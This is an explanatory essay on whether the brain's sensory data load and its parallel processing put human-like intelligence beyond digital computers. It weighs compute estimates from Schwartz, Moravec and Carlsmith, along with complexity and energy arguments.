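# Whether the volume of sensory data puts brain-like intelligence out of reach of digital computers

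## What the question asks

The eyes, ears, skin and the rest of the body send the brain a continuous flow of signals. This report calls that flow the sensory stream, and uses the same term for what a machine's cameras, microphones and other sensors send to its processors. The brain processes its stream in many places at the same time. Some people infer that digital computers could never do the processing such a stream requires, at least not at an acceptable speed and price, and that intelligence like ours is therefore out of their reach. Some critics of this view think that machines can do the processing, while others think that a machine could reason and learn without it.

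### Half a second with a ball

Catching a ball shows what the senses and the brain have to do. Cesqui, Mezzetti and colleagues (2015), in *Gaze Behavior in One-Handed Catching and Its Relation with Interceptive Performance*, had nine people stand six metres from a screen and catch balls shot through a hole in it at 9 to 14 metres per second. The shortest flights lasted 0.55 seconds, and on those, eight of the nine people caught fewer than 40 per cent of the balls. Each catcher first followed the ball with a mixture of smooth eye movements and quick corrective jumps, then tracked it without jumps, and stopped tracking it shortly before it arrived. The ball crossed the field of view too fast for the eyes alone to follow, so the catchers also had to turn their heads.

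The timing of the hand is even tighter. Cesqui, Russo and colleagues (2016), in *Grasping in One-Handed Catching in Relation to Performance*, fitted eleven people with a glove with joint sensors. In successful catches on the fastest flights, the fingers began to close about 91 milliseconds before the ball arrived and reached their top closing speed, on average, within about 5 milliseconds of contact. Each person touched more than 90 per cent of the balls, but the share they held on to ranged from 2 to 85 per cent.

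The catcher acts on slightly old information, because signals take time to get from the eye to the muscles. In *Intercepting moving targets*, Brenner, Bom and Smeets (2026) asked 22 people to hit a disc moving across a screen, and made the disc jump a centimetre sideways once the finger had set off. The finger's path began to change about 114 milliseconds after the jump, in a task that took roughly half a second. If the same delay holds for catching, nothing the catcher sees after about the first 0.44 seconds of a 0.55-second flight can alter the catch. According to *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture*, information from the last 100 to 200 milliseconds may come too late, depending on how complex the action is. The catcher therefore has to predict where the ball will be. Prediction alone would fail whenever the target did something unexpected, as *Predictive and Reactive Control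 During Interception* points out, so the brain also keeps correcting the movement while new signals can still affect it.

### The argument in four premises

The catcher faces a flood of incoming data and a deadline for making sense of it. The argument against digital machines generalises from cases like this one:

1. The senses deliver a huge stream of data.
2. Making use of that stream takes an enormous amount of parallel processing, which means many calculations at the same time.
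3. Digital machines cannot supply that processing at a bearable cost in time, money or energy.
4. Brain-like intelligence, or even general intelligence, requires it.

If all four are true, digital machines will not reach such intelligence at a bearable cost.

Premises 2 and 3 are decades old. In *The New Connectionism*, the computer scientist Jacob Schwartz (1988) described a school of artificial intelligence researchers who held that the brain gets its speed from hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons working in parallel. They argued that a coherent perception forms in little more than ten times the reaction time of a single neuron, which is too fast for a process that scans the incoming data item by item or passes it through a long series of stages. Schwartz also estimated that imitating a brain neuron by neuron would take far more arithmetic than the supercomputers he foresaw could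 perform. But he added that computation rates many orders of magnitude lower might be enough if someone could discover the logical content of the brain's activity.

The argument fails if any one of its four premises is false. Critics who deny premise 3 can accept that the stream is huge and needs heavy processing, but argue that hardware can do that processing at a tolerable price. Schwartz's caveat suggests an objection to premise 2, since a machine might get the same use out of the stream with much less work than the neurons do. Critics who think that intelligence does not need the stream deny premise 4, and they can accept the other three. Premise 1 is harder to reject outright, but it could mislead if the receptors in the eye register a great deal that the brain never uses.

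### Bits, operations and bandwidth

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether a tossed coin shows heads. Identifying one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three such questions, or 3 bits. In general, identifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. A bit rate is the amount of information per second, and it depends heavily on where one measures it.

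Suppose a camera with a million pixels films the ball, recording each pixel as an 8-bit number 30 times a second. Its raw bit rate is 1,000,000 × 8 × 30, or 240 million bits per second. Suppose also that the catcher's only decision is which of eight places to put the hand in, once every half second. Each choice carries 3 bits, so the behaviour carries 6 bits per second. Since the same ball can give such different rates, it means little to quote a bit rate for the senses without specifying the stage: the receptors (the cells that turn light, sound or pressure into signals), the nerves that carry those signals onward, or the resulting behaviour.

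Operations per second are a different quantity: the number of elementary calculations, such as additions and multiplications, that a system does each second. Engineers write FLOP/s when the calculations are floating-point ones, which handle fractions and very large numbers. A program can find what has moved in the camera's picture by subtracting each pixel from the same pixel in the previous picture, which takes 30 million operations per second. A program that did a thousand operations on every pixel, perhaps to work out the ball's outline and speed, would need 30 billion. The incoming bit rate is the same for both programs, so premise 1 does not establish premise 2 by itself. A huge stream requires enormous processing only if the system has to do many operations on each piece of it.

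Serial processing means doing one calculation after another. A clerk who adds one pair of numbers per second needs a thousand seconds for a thousand pairs, whereas a thousand clerks working in parallel need one second. The extra clerks don't help if each sum starts from the previous result.

The retina resembles the roomful of clerks. In Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), the neurobiologist Liqun Luo describes a professional tennis player returning a serve. The moving ball activates many light-sensitive cells together, and by the time their signals have crossed two or three connections, parallel circuits have extracted the ball's location, direction and speed. The longer route from eye to brain to spinal cord to muscle is still a series of steps, so the brain uses both parallel and serial processing. In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), the philosophers Paul and Patricia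 Churchland wrote that the retina presents almost a million signals to the brain at once, while a desktop computer of the time took in data 8, 16 or 32 elements at a time. They also wrote that when a small input needs many millions of rapid, repeated steps, the brain does very badly and a conventional computer excels.

However, some digital computers have many processors working in parallel, so comparing a brain with a one-processor machine cannot settle premise 3.

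Adding processors may not be enough either, because each one needs data. Memory bandwidth is the amount of stored data that a machine can move to its processors each second. A vision program might use a billion stored numbers, one byte (8 bits) each, and have to read all of them again for every picture. To process 30 pictures a second, it would need 30 billion bytes per second from memory. If the memory can deliver only 10 billion, the program can process only ten pictures a second, however fast the processors do arithmetic.

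### Running a skill and learning it

The running load is the computation needed to handle sensory data as it arrives, such as during the half second it takes to catch a ball. The learning load is the data and computation needed to acquire an ability from experience or training, such as learning to catch by trying with many balls.

The simple neural networks that Churchland and Churchland describe show the difference between training and running. Such a network consists of layers of units joined by connections of varying strength. To train it, researchers supply example inputs with the outputs they want and repeatedly adjust the connection strengths until the network produces those outputs. To run it, they feed in a new input, which passes through the layers once. Engineers can train a network in advance and copy the finished connection strengths into any number of machines, but each machine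 must perform the running computation for as long as it operates.

The case for premise 4 also depends on which kind of intelligence it is about. Brain-like intelligence is the full range of human abilities, including perception and skilled movement. Some version of premise 4 is then true almost by definition, because a system that cannot cope with a rich sensory stream in time lacks some of those abilities, though how rich the stream has to be is still open. General intelligence is the ability to reason, learn and solve unfamiliar problems across many subjects, whether or not the system can see or move. If premise 4 is about general intelligence, it needs an argument. For example, one of the volunteers in Rome caught 2 per cent of the balls, but nobody would infer from that score how well the person reasons.

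So the answer may vary from case to case. A robot that plays cricket must finish its computation while the ball is in the air. A program that proves theorems has no such deadline and may take in no sensory data while it works. Learning could still be a problem for it if the concepts it reasons with can come only from perception and action. The cricketing robot might need little computation to run but more practice than anyone can provide.

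### Three ways to be prohibitive

People who call the volume of sensory data "prohibitive" could mean that a digital computer cannot process it even in principle, that processing it would take too long to be useful, or that processing it would cost too much.

Parallelism does not support the claim of impossibility, because a serial digital machine can reproduce any digital parallel computation. Suppose a parallel machine has 1,000 simple processors that each make one step at every tick of a clock. The serial machine keeps a list of every value those processors hold. It uses that list to work out each processor's step in turn and writes the results on a second list. It needs two lists because each processor's step depends on the values held before the tick. When the second list is complete, it replaces the first, and the serial machine moves on to the next tick. At the end, the serial machine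 holds exactly the same numbers as the parallel one.

A serial machine needs P × T steps, plus some bookkeeping, to do what P parallel processors do in T ticks. How much longer it takes depends on how fast each machine makes a step. Leaving the bookkeeping aside, if the 1,000 processors each make 1,000 steps per second, a serial machine that makes 10,000 steps per second takes a hundred times as long. One that makes a million steps per second keeps pace with them.

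The philosopher John Searle, a prominent critic of the idea that running a program is enough for having a mind, fully accepted that a serial machine can compute any function a parallel one can. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) also noted that researchers of the day usually ran their brain-inspired networks on serial computers. His objection is that manipulating symbols does not amount to understanding what they mean. More processing power would not answer that objection, and refuting it would not strengthen the four premises.

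This result does not automatically apply to the brain. Churchland and Churchland pointed out that a neuron's firing rate varies continuously with its input, so the brain is not a digital parallel machine. They nevertheless held that a digital computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time can compute any input-output function that follows rules. Applying this to the brain requires assuming that its responses follow such a function, and that numbers of limited precision capture whatever matters in its signals. In support of the assumption about precision, Luo notes in Nautilus that most quantities in the nervous system vary by a few per cent through noise alone. Many more digits would mostly describe the noise. Someone who rejects these assumptions has an objection in principle to digital machines, but it concerns the nature of the brain's signals and has little to do with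 their volume.

The remaining questions are about speed and cost. Churchland and Churchland recall that early realistic simulations of object recognition took far longer than a real visual system does, even though signals travel roughly a million times faster in a computer than in the brain. But they allowed that a vast crowd of people imitating a brain's neurons by hand might make a slow but working brain, and by their account Searle also insisted that speed is irrelevant to whether something thinks. How much slowness matters depends on the task. A mathematician may be happy to wait a week for a proof, but a prediction of where a ball will land is useless once it has landed. Being too slow is therefore a much more serious objection to a claim of brain-like intelligence than to a claim of general intelligence.

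Buying and powering more processors can shorten a calculation, but only if parts of it can run at the same time. If a calculation takes one processor 100 seconds and divides evenly, 200 processors finish it in half a second. If 10 of those 100 seconds consist of steps that must run in sequence, adding processors of the same speed cannot bring the total below 10 seconds. Where the work does divide, the question becomes what the hardware costs, which changes from year to year. When Schwartz made his comparison in 1988, he thought the largest supercomputers of the coming decade would probably not exceed a trillion arithmetic operations per second.

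## The case that the sensory load is out of reach

The case rests largely on figures from scientists who wanted to build brain-like machines. In the 1980s and early 1990s, they compared the brain with the computers of their day, found an enormous gap, and took it as a reason to design different computers. None of them concluded that the volume of sensory data would permanently keep digital machines from brain-like intelligence, so anyone who argues this is going further than they did. Liqun Luo did not conclude it either. In 2018 he still rated the brain above the best computers for flexibility and learning, but he wrote in Nautilus that engineers were already copying its parallelism.

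### Counting the brain's operations

Jacob Schwartz worked out his estimate in Daedalus' *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), an issue of the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He started from about 100 billion neurons, or 10¹¹, and allowed that there might be ten times as many. Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses (spikes), which act on other neurons at junctions called synapses. Schwartz assumed that a neuron has about 10,000 incoming synapses, and that it takes four bytes to describe the momentary chemical state of each one. For a single neuron, the sum goes like this:

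- The neuron combines 10,000 bytes of input with 40,000 bytes of synapse state, or 50,000 bytes in all.
- It does this about 100 times a second, which makes 5 million bytes per second.
- Schwartz put the arithmetic involved at 10 million operations per second, which works out at two for every byte.

Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gives 10¹⁸ operations per second for the whole brain. That is a million times the trillion (10¹²) he expected of the next decade's supercomputers, a gap of twenty doublings in speed. He also estimated that the brain has roughly 10¹⁶ bytes of long-term memory, ten million times the capacity of a large magnetic disk of 1988. He thought that even with hundreds of improved disks, a supercomputer was unlikely to reach more than 1 per cent of that within the decade.

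Schwartz's figures also imply a memory bandwidth problem. A computer that kept all this data in a separate memory would have to move 5 × 10¹⁷ bytes to its processors every second. The brain avoids most of that traffic because each synapse stores its own state where the signal arrives. The cognitive scientist David Rumelhart, in *The Architecture of Mind*, made this a principle of connectionism, the approach that models intelligence with networks of simple neuron-like units. Such a network stores its long-term knowledge in the connections, so the knowledge is part of the processor.

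Schwartz gave his estimates an uncertainty of roughly a factor of 100, so the true number behind his figure of 10¹⁸ operations per second could lie between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰. He offered the estimates to show how hard a job neuroscientists face, and he did not claim that computers could never catch up. The largest supercomputers have since passed 10¹⁸ operations per second. Schwartz's figure also covers everything the brain does, including remembering and planning, so it does not measure the sensory load on its own.

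His other caveat, that far lower rates might be enough, weakens premise 2 more, and his essay contains a reason to take it seriously. Growing neurons connect by fairly coarse rules and do not work in step with one another. Evolution, too, can reach a new design only through small changes that each bring some advantage. Schwartz therefore doubted that brains can use the most efficient methods available to computers, in which thousands of pieces of data must come together in an exact sequence and one mistimed step ruins the result. If he was right, a count of neural operations measures the work required by the brain's methods, and a computer may be able to do the same job with fewer operations.

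Noise is another reason to think the count is too high. In Luo's example, each neuron represents a quantity to about one part in 100, and a neuron that averages the signals of 100 such neurons can reach about one part in 1,000. A computer gets that precision from a single 10-bit number. A count of all hundred neurons' operations therefore includes some that only compensate for noise, which a digital machine does not have to do. The roboticist Hans Moravec later started from the retina and arrived at a much lower figure for the whole brain.

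But the estimate could also be too low. *Computation in the Age of Neuroscience* (Sejnowski and Churchland, 1993) describes what it takes to simulate one neuron down to the ions that cross its membrane. The computer has to solve thousands of linked equations for every simulated millisecond, in time steps as short as the fastest process that matters. A powerful workstation of the time needed minutes to simulate one millisecond. Even at one minute per millisecond, the simulation would run 60,000 times slower than the neuron, and the brain has 100 billion neurons.

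The dispute is about which physical details a machine would have to copy. Schwartz wrote that, as far as anyone knew, the nervous system cannot use the exact size of a spike, or its arrival time to within about two milliseconds, so he treated each spike as a single bit. Sejnowski and Churchland regarded the timing of spikes as partly analogue, meaning that it can vary continuously. If very fine timing is essential to perception, 10¹⁸ might be too small. But a neuron's many moving ions are no evidence that intelligence depends on tracking each of them.

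### A hundred steps

Reaction times support a different argument, about how many steps the brain can take in sequence. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, pointed out that people can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds for each basic step. If a step takes five milliseconds, only a hundred can happen one after another in half a second. The best artificial intelligence programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general.

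Rumelhart applied the same limit to memory retrieval and sentence comprehension, and asked that explanations of all these abilities use no more than about a hundred elementary steps in sequence. He noted that one could build a serial computer out of neuron-like units, but that it would exceed the limit on all but the simplest tasks. To do so much in so few steps, the brain must carry out a great many operations in parallel.

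The Necker cube shows how that might work. It is a line drawing of a cube that people see first with one corner nearest, then with another. When the view flips, every edge and corner changes its apparent position at once. Feldman and colleagues modelled this with a network of 26 units and 138 links. Some units represent the orientation of a corner, others represent which of two corners is nearer, and two represent the competing views of the whole cube. Consistent units raise each other's activity, while conflicting units suppress each other. Each unit repeatedly adds up its inputs and passes on the result until one consistent set is fully active and the other is inactive. A few rounds can settle many connected decisions together, whereas a serial program would have to work through them one by one.

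The number of steps is uncertain. Schwartz's factor of little more than ten would allow far fewer, but elsewhere he wrote of a few hundred successive stages. He also called the timing only a weak clue to how the brain works, because a neuron is far more complex than an electronic switch, and one stage of neural processing might be equivalent to ten or more stages of switching.

This uncertainty matters little for computers, because the hundred-step limit comes from the slowness of neurons. Feldman and colleagues put electronic components at about a million times faster, as does Rumelhart. In the half second that gives the brain a hundred steps, a serial machine could take 100 million. That would be enough if each of the brain's steps consisted of fewer than a million small operations. On Schwartz's figures, 100 million steps would be far too few, because half a second at 10¹⁸ operations per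 second comes to 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The personal computer that Luo described in 2018, which did 10 billion operations per second, would need about nineteen months to perform them.

So the hundred-step argument is a strong argument about brains, but it counts against digital machines only when combined with an estimate of how much the brain does at each step. Churchland and Churchland explained why that amount matters so much. In a layered network with a processor for every unit, a layer of a hundred million units takes no longer than a layer of four. A serial machine has to visit the units in turn, so every added unit reduces its speed advantage. The Churchlands concluded that artificial intelligence remained a real prospect in a machine that was itself massively parallel.

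Wiring such a machine is also a problem. According to Luo, a mammalian neuron has on average about 1,000 inputs and as many outputs, whereas a transistor has three terminals. Feldman and colleagues considered the number of connections a much more serious constraint for artificial systems than speed. In the conventional chips they knew, one element rarely sent its output to even six others. A fast chip can partly make up for this by sending many signals down the same wire in turn, but doing so uses up some of its speed.

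### Searching a picture

Some methods of vision would need more neurons than the brain has. Feldman and colleagues noted that more than a million cells carry signals out of each retina. A method that reserved one unit for every possible line between two of a million points would need about 500 billion units, five times the number of neurons in the brain. Parallel processing cannot make such a method practical, because the number of units needed grows too quickly with the size of the picture. The computer scientist John Tsotsos found a far worse case.

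In *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks*, Tsotsos analysed two versions of visual search, the task of finding a target in an image. In the bottom-up version, the searcher works from the pixels alone, while in the task-directed version, knowledge of the task guides the search.

Bottom-up search is hard because any group of pixels might belong to an object, and there is no way to tell in advance which ones do. Counting the empty group, three pixels form 8 possible groups, and n pixels form 2ⁿ. A picture of only ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ groups, which is more than 10³⁰. A machine that tested one group per operation, at Schwartz's figure of 10¹⁸ operations per second for the brain, would take about 40,000 years to test them all. Adding one more row of ten pixels would make the search take 1,024 times as long.

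There might be a faster method than trying every group, a possibility that the theory of NP-completeness covers. A problem belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Tsotsos proved that bottom-up visual search is NP-complete in the size of the image.

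Task-directed search is easy by comparison. Tsotsos showed that the time it takes grows in proportion to the number of items in the display. His article *Analyzing vision at the complexity level* (1990) argues that animals search scenes too often and too well to be solving the general problem exactly. They must approximate and direct their limited resources to the task at hand. Tsotsos argued that these constraints point to a form of attention that uses knowledge of the specific problem.

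Studies of animals are consistent with this account. *The Search Image Hypothesis in Animal behavior* connects task-directed search with many natural problems in which an animal is looking for a particular target and attention changes how it searches. Eye movements may similarly reduce how much the brain has to process. Sejnowski and Churchland reported a proposal by the computer scientist Dana Ballard that the brain processes only about the central 2 per cent of the visual field in detail. The eyes jump about every 300 milliseconds, and they return most often to whatever matters for the current task. Because most of the world stays still, the eyes can return to a detail when it is needed, and the brain does not have to keep a full model of the scene.

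The complexity result fails as an argument against digital machines in particular because it applies to brains as much as to computers. Parallelism is almost no help against exponential growth, since doubling the number of processors allows for only one more pixel. Brains cope by avoiding the general problem, and nothing in Tsotsos's proof prevents a machine from doing the same. NP-completeness also describes how the time needed for the hardest cases grows, which leaves open how long a typical photograph would take.

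A machine that searches efficiently has to know something about what it is looking for, and either its designers supply that knowledge or the machine has to learn it. If it has to learn it, some of the computing load may shift from running to learning. The proof does not establish how large the learning load would be.

More recently, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argued in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that no practical method can learn from examples of human behaviour to produce a program that behaves even roughly as people do. They claimed that a fast method for doing this would also solve problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the examples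 are distributed. A repaired proof would need to define "human-like" exactly and allow for the built-in biases of actual learning systems, which make some patterns much easier to learn than others. Of all the arguments here, van Rooij and colleagues' is the closest to a claim that human-like machines are out of reach, but it isn't specific to the senses and would apply just as well to a system that learned only from text.

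### The price in energy

A honeybee's brain has about a million neurons and takes up a few cubic millimetres, yet the bee can see, smell, fly, navigate over long distances and remember which flowers it has visited. Sejnowski and Churchland estimated that this brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second, a thousand times as many as the most powerful computers they knew of, and uses less than 10 microwatts (millionths of a watt). They called the estimate rough and conservative. That is 10 million operations per second for each neuron, the same rate as in Schwartz's sum, so the estimate is open to the same doubt about how much of that activity a machine would need to copy.

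They also judged the bee's brain to be about ten million times more energy-efficient than the best manufactured computer. On that basis, a computer doing the same work would draw up to 100 watts. A human brain has 100,000 times as many neurons, and scaling up in proportion gives 10 million watts. No robot could carry a power supply of that size, but a large building could have one. Taken at face value, the energy requirement is a serious obstacle to a mobile machine but a much smaller one to a stationary machine. The comparison dates from the early 1990s, and engineers have since greatly reduced the energy each operation takes.

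In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (2022) made a broader argument: real information processing takes energy, in amounts that depend on the material doing it. He was objecting to the view, held by many philosophers, that thinking does not depend on its material, so that silicon would do as well as neurons. His argument is a good reason not to assume that a design that works in neurons will have manageable energy needs in silicon. It doesn't show that every silicon design would need too much energy, which has to be judged by looking at particular circuits.

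Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, thought that digital circuits waste much of what a transistor can do. As Schwartz explained, a digital circuit uses each transistor as a simple switch, so it takes several dozen of them to add two decimal digits and hundreds to multiply two numbers. In an analogue circuit, a voltage represents the number, and a few transistors can multiply approximately. Engineers had nevertheless mostly abandoned analogue computing, because each additional digit of precision costs much more than the one before, and because voltages drift, so the machine cannot store its results for long. Mead realised that neither drawback matters much in the first stages of processing sights and sounds, because the incoming signals have limited precision and these stages need little stored information.

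Mead built chips to test the idea. One of them, a silicon retina about a centimetre square, smoothed the image, enhanced its contrast and processed motion on about a milliwatt. Sejnowski and Churchland wrote that special-purpose digital equipment for the same job would have been about as large as a washing machine. This is the most direct evidence for the case, because it compares two machines on the same sensory task without relying on a guess about how many operations a neuron performs. But it covers only the earliest part of seeing, and Mead's chip left out many circuits of a real retina. The later stages of vision depend on memory, where digital machines are better, so a robot could combine an analogue eye with a digital computer.

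Chip designers also expected digital hardware to improve. Sejnowski and Churchland printed a comparison by Federico Faggin, who had played a leading role in digital chip technology before turning to analogue chips. In his figures for 1991, dedicated analogue chips made a hundred times as many connection updates per watt as dedicated digital chips, and 500,000 times as many as conventional digital computers. But he expected the dedicated digital chips of 2000 to match the analogue chips of 1991.

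Sejnowski and Churchland thought that digital machines had a deeper handicap in how they approached perception, and gave the example of reading postcodes. A digital reader typically worked out which marks belonged to which numeral before trying to recognise each numeral, so a mistake in the first stage ruined the second. The best machines could read less than half of real mail. Brains seem to do both jobs together, using a guess about the numeral to decide where it ends, and they expected analogue chips to do the same. Postal services now rely on digital machines to read handwritten addresses, so the problem, though hard, did not require analogue hardware.

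## The case that the load is large but affordable

Hans Moravec learned how much computation perception requires in the early 1970s, when he wrote programs that judged depth from pairs of images. The mainframe he used was far too slow to do even that in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that the prevailing view was then against him. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

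Moravec agreed with much of the pessimists' premise. Writing on Edge, a website that publishes debates among scientists, he described the raw data from the eyes and ears as enough to overwhelm past and present computers. But he thought the shortfall had a definite size, and that falling hardware prices would close it.

### From one retina to a whole brain

Moravec started from the retina because neuroscientists know roughly what it does, and because robot builders had written programs that do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the calculation:

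- About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries signals about one patch of the image.
- The retina tests each patch for an edge or a movement about ten times a second, which makes 10 million assessments per second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such assessment, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second.
- The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that factor gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

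The figure for the retina is modest. The personal computer that Luo described in 2018 did ten times as many operations per second. (An instruction is not quite the same as a floating-point operation, but the difference is small beside the other uncertainties here.)

The last step is much less certain, because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does about as much useful computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. In the mid-1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³ for the whole brain. He switched to volume in the 1990s because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the estimate rose tenfold.

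Even the ratio of volumes is uncertain. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes the brain at least 30,000 times as large. Another published measurement of the retina's size is larger and gives a ratio of about 4,000. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) collects several such comparisons. The brain has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, uses about 4,000 times as much energy, and has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Depending on which ratio is used, scaling up Moravec's 10⁹ operations per second for the retina gives between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the brain. The top of that range is still a thousand times below Schwartz's 10¹⁸.

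### Why the two counts differ by 10,000

Moravec's total works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of 100 billion neurons, while Schwartz allowed 10 million per neuron. Moravec conceded that his allowance is probably too small to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He was estimating the computing power needed by an efficient program that does the job of about a thousand neurons together. Such a program can find an edge by comparing brightness values, without reproducing the cells that find it in the eye. Schwartz estimated the computation done by the neurons themselves, synapse by synapse.

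Estimating a system's computation by counting its parts can give a figure that is far too high, as an example from Carlsmith shows. Nvidia's V100, a graphics processor, has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The chip actually does about 10¹⁴, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Neurons are not transistors, so the example doesn't show how large the overestimate would be for a brain. But there is some evidence of redundancy in brains. Carlsmith cites work by Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggesting that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons.

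Moravec's approach saves hardware, but it requires programmers to search for efficient methods. On Edge he accepted that imitating the brain in finer detail would take more computation, "maybe a lot", but pointed out that it would spare programmers this search. With good models of neurons and a wiring diagram, they could simply run the network. That has also proved hard. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and a shortage of computing power did not seem to be the main reason.

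### More than edges

Moravec's program also leaves out some of what the retina does, such as adapting to changes in lighting, anticipating the path of a moving object, responding when an expected flash fails to appear, and helping to suppress vision while the eyes jump. Neuroscientists may yet find other functions of the retina.

More recent models are meant to capture all of this at once by predicting the spikes that the retina sends to the brain. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer neural network on salamander cells viewing natural images, and its predictions came close to the limit set by the cells' own variability. Batty and colleagues (2017) used a different kind of network on primate cells and accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation that a model could explain. Carlsmith estimates that the two networks need about 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s for each optic nerve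 fibre, whereas Moravec allowed 1,000. That amounts to 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, and scaling up to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

Those networks would show that Moravec underestimated the computation needed for the eye alone by a factor of at least 10,000, but only if they are no larger than they need to be, and Carlsmith gives good reasons to doubt that. The computation per cell depends heavily on how many cells share the network. For the salamander model, it falls from about 2 billion FLOP/s in a typical experiment to about 10 million if 2,500 cells share the network. That shared network would take in a picture of 50 by 50 points and use about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. A network that names the objects in colour photographs takes in about sixty times as many values and, at ten pictures a second, can run on half as much computation. Predicting spikes is also more demanding than a robot's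 task, because the robot needs to know where an edge is but doesn't need to know exactly when a salamander's cell would have fired.

It is harder to test whether the rest of the brain resembles the retina. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has denser connections, and more of its signals loop back to earlier stages. It probably also changes more with experience. These differences could mean that imitating a cubic centimetre of cortex takes more computation than imitating the same volume of retina. Moravec suspected it would take less, because vision matters so much to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Several retina specialists whom Carlsmith interviewed were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. The calculation is therefore reasonable evidence about how much computation is needed to find edges and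 movement, but only a rough guide for everything else the brain does.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to forecast when AI might match human abilities. He consulted more than 30 experts, and warned that his way of finding them may have favoured people inclined towards low estimates. He asked how much computation would be enough to do the brain's tasks, rather than the minimum needed. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might use fewer.

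Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the work done by the brain's parts. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he assumes that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. The simplest model uses one floating-point operation per spike to add the synapse's strength to the neuron's voltage. Allowing up to 100 operations per spike, to cover more complicated behaviour at the synapse, gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Separate estimates for learning and for determining when each neuron fires fall in much the same range.

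The low spike rate accounts for much of the difference from the estimate by Schwartz, who updated every neuron a hundred times a second. If his 10¹⁵ synapses each received one spike per second, and each spike required the same ten operations, his total would fall to 10¹⁶ operations per second. Carlsmith based the low rate partly on the brain's energy supply. Peter Lennie (2003) calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each neuron of the cortex would take more energy than the entire brain normally uses.

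This saving depends on synapses needing no computation between spikes. If a machine had to update every synapse each millisecond, even one operation per update would bring the total to between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸, close to Schwartz's figure. Some senses need even finer timing. Neurons in the owl's hearing system can register differences of less than ten microseconds. Carlsmith thought such cases might be too rare to change the total much, but he acknowledged that it could rise greatly if many neurons needed that precision.

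The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scales up the machine's computation to the whole brain. Moravec's calculation is one example. Carlsmith applied the method to the visual cortex, using an image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2, which needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to classify ten pictures a second. For his middle estimate, he assumed that human-level recognition would take 100 times more computation, and that such recognition occupies 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain's capacity. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith admitted to making up both assumptions. He likened comparing the network with the visual cortex to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and wondered whether the comparison made sense at all.

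The limit method starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most about 10²² erasures per second. Carlsmith thought the true requirement was unlikely to exceed limits of this kind, though he did not consider the argument conclusive. For the communication method, he cited the research group AI Impacts, which compared how quickly brains and computers pass messages around their networks. It estimated 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith had not vetted.

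He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at below 10 per cent.

In 2020 a V100 cost about $10,000, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take ten cards and $100,000. The top of the mechanistic range would take 1,000 cards and $10 million. Even Schwartz's 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would take 10,000 cards and about $100 million, which is a lot for one artificial brain but an amount a big company could afford.

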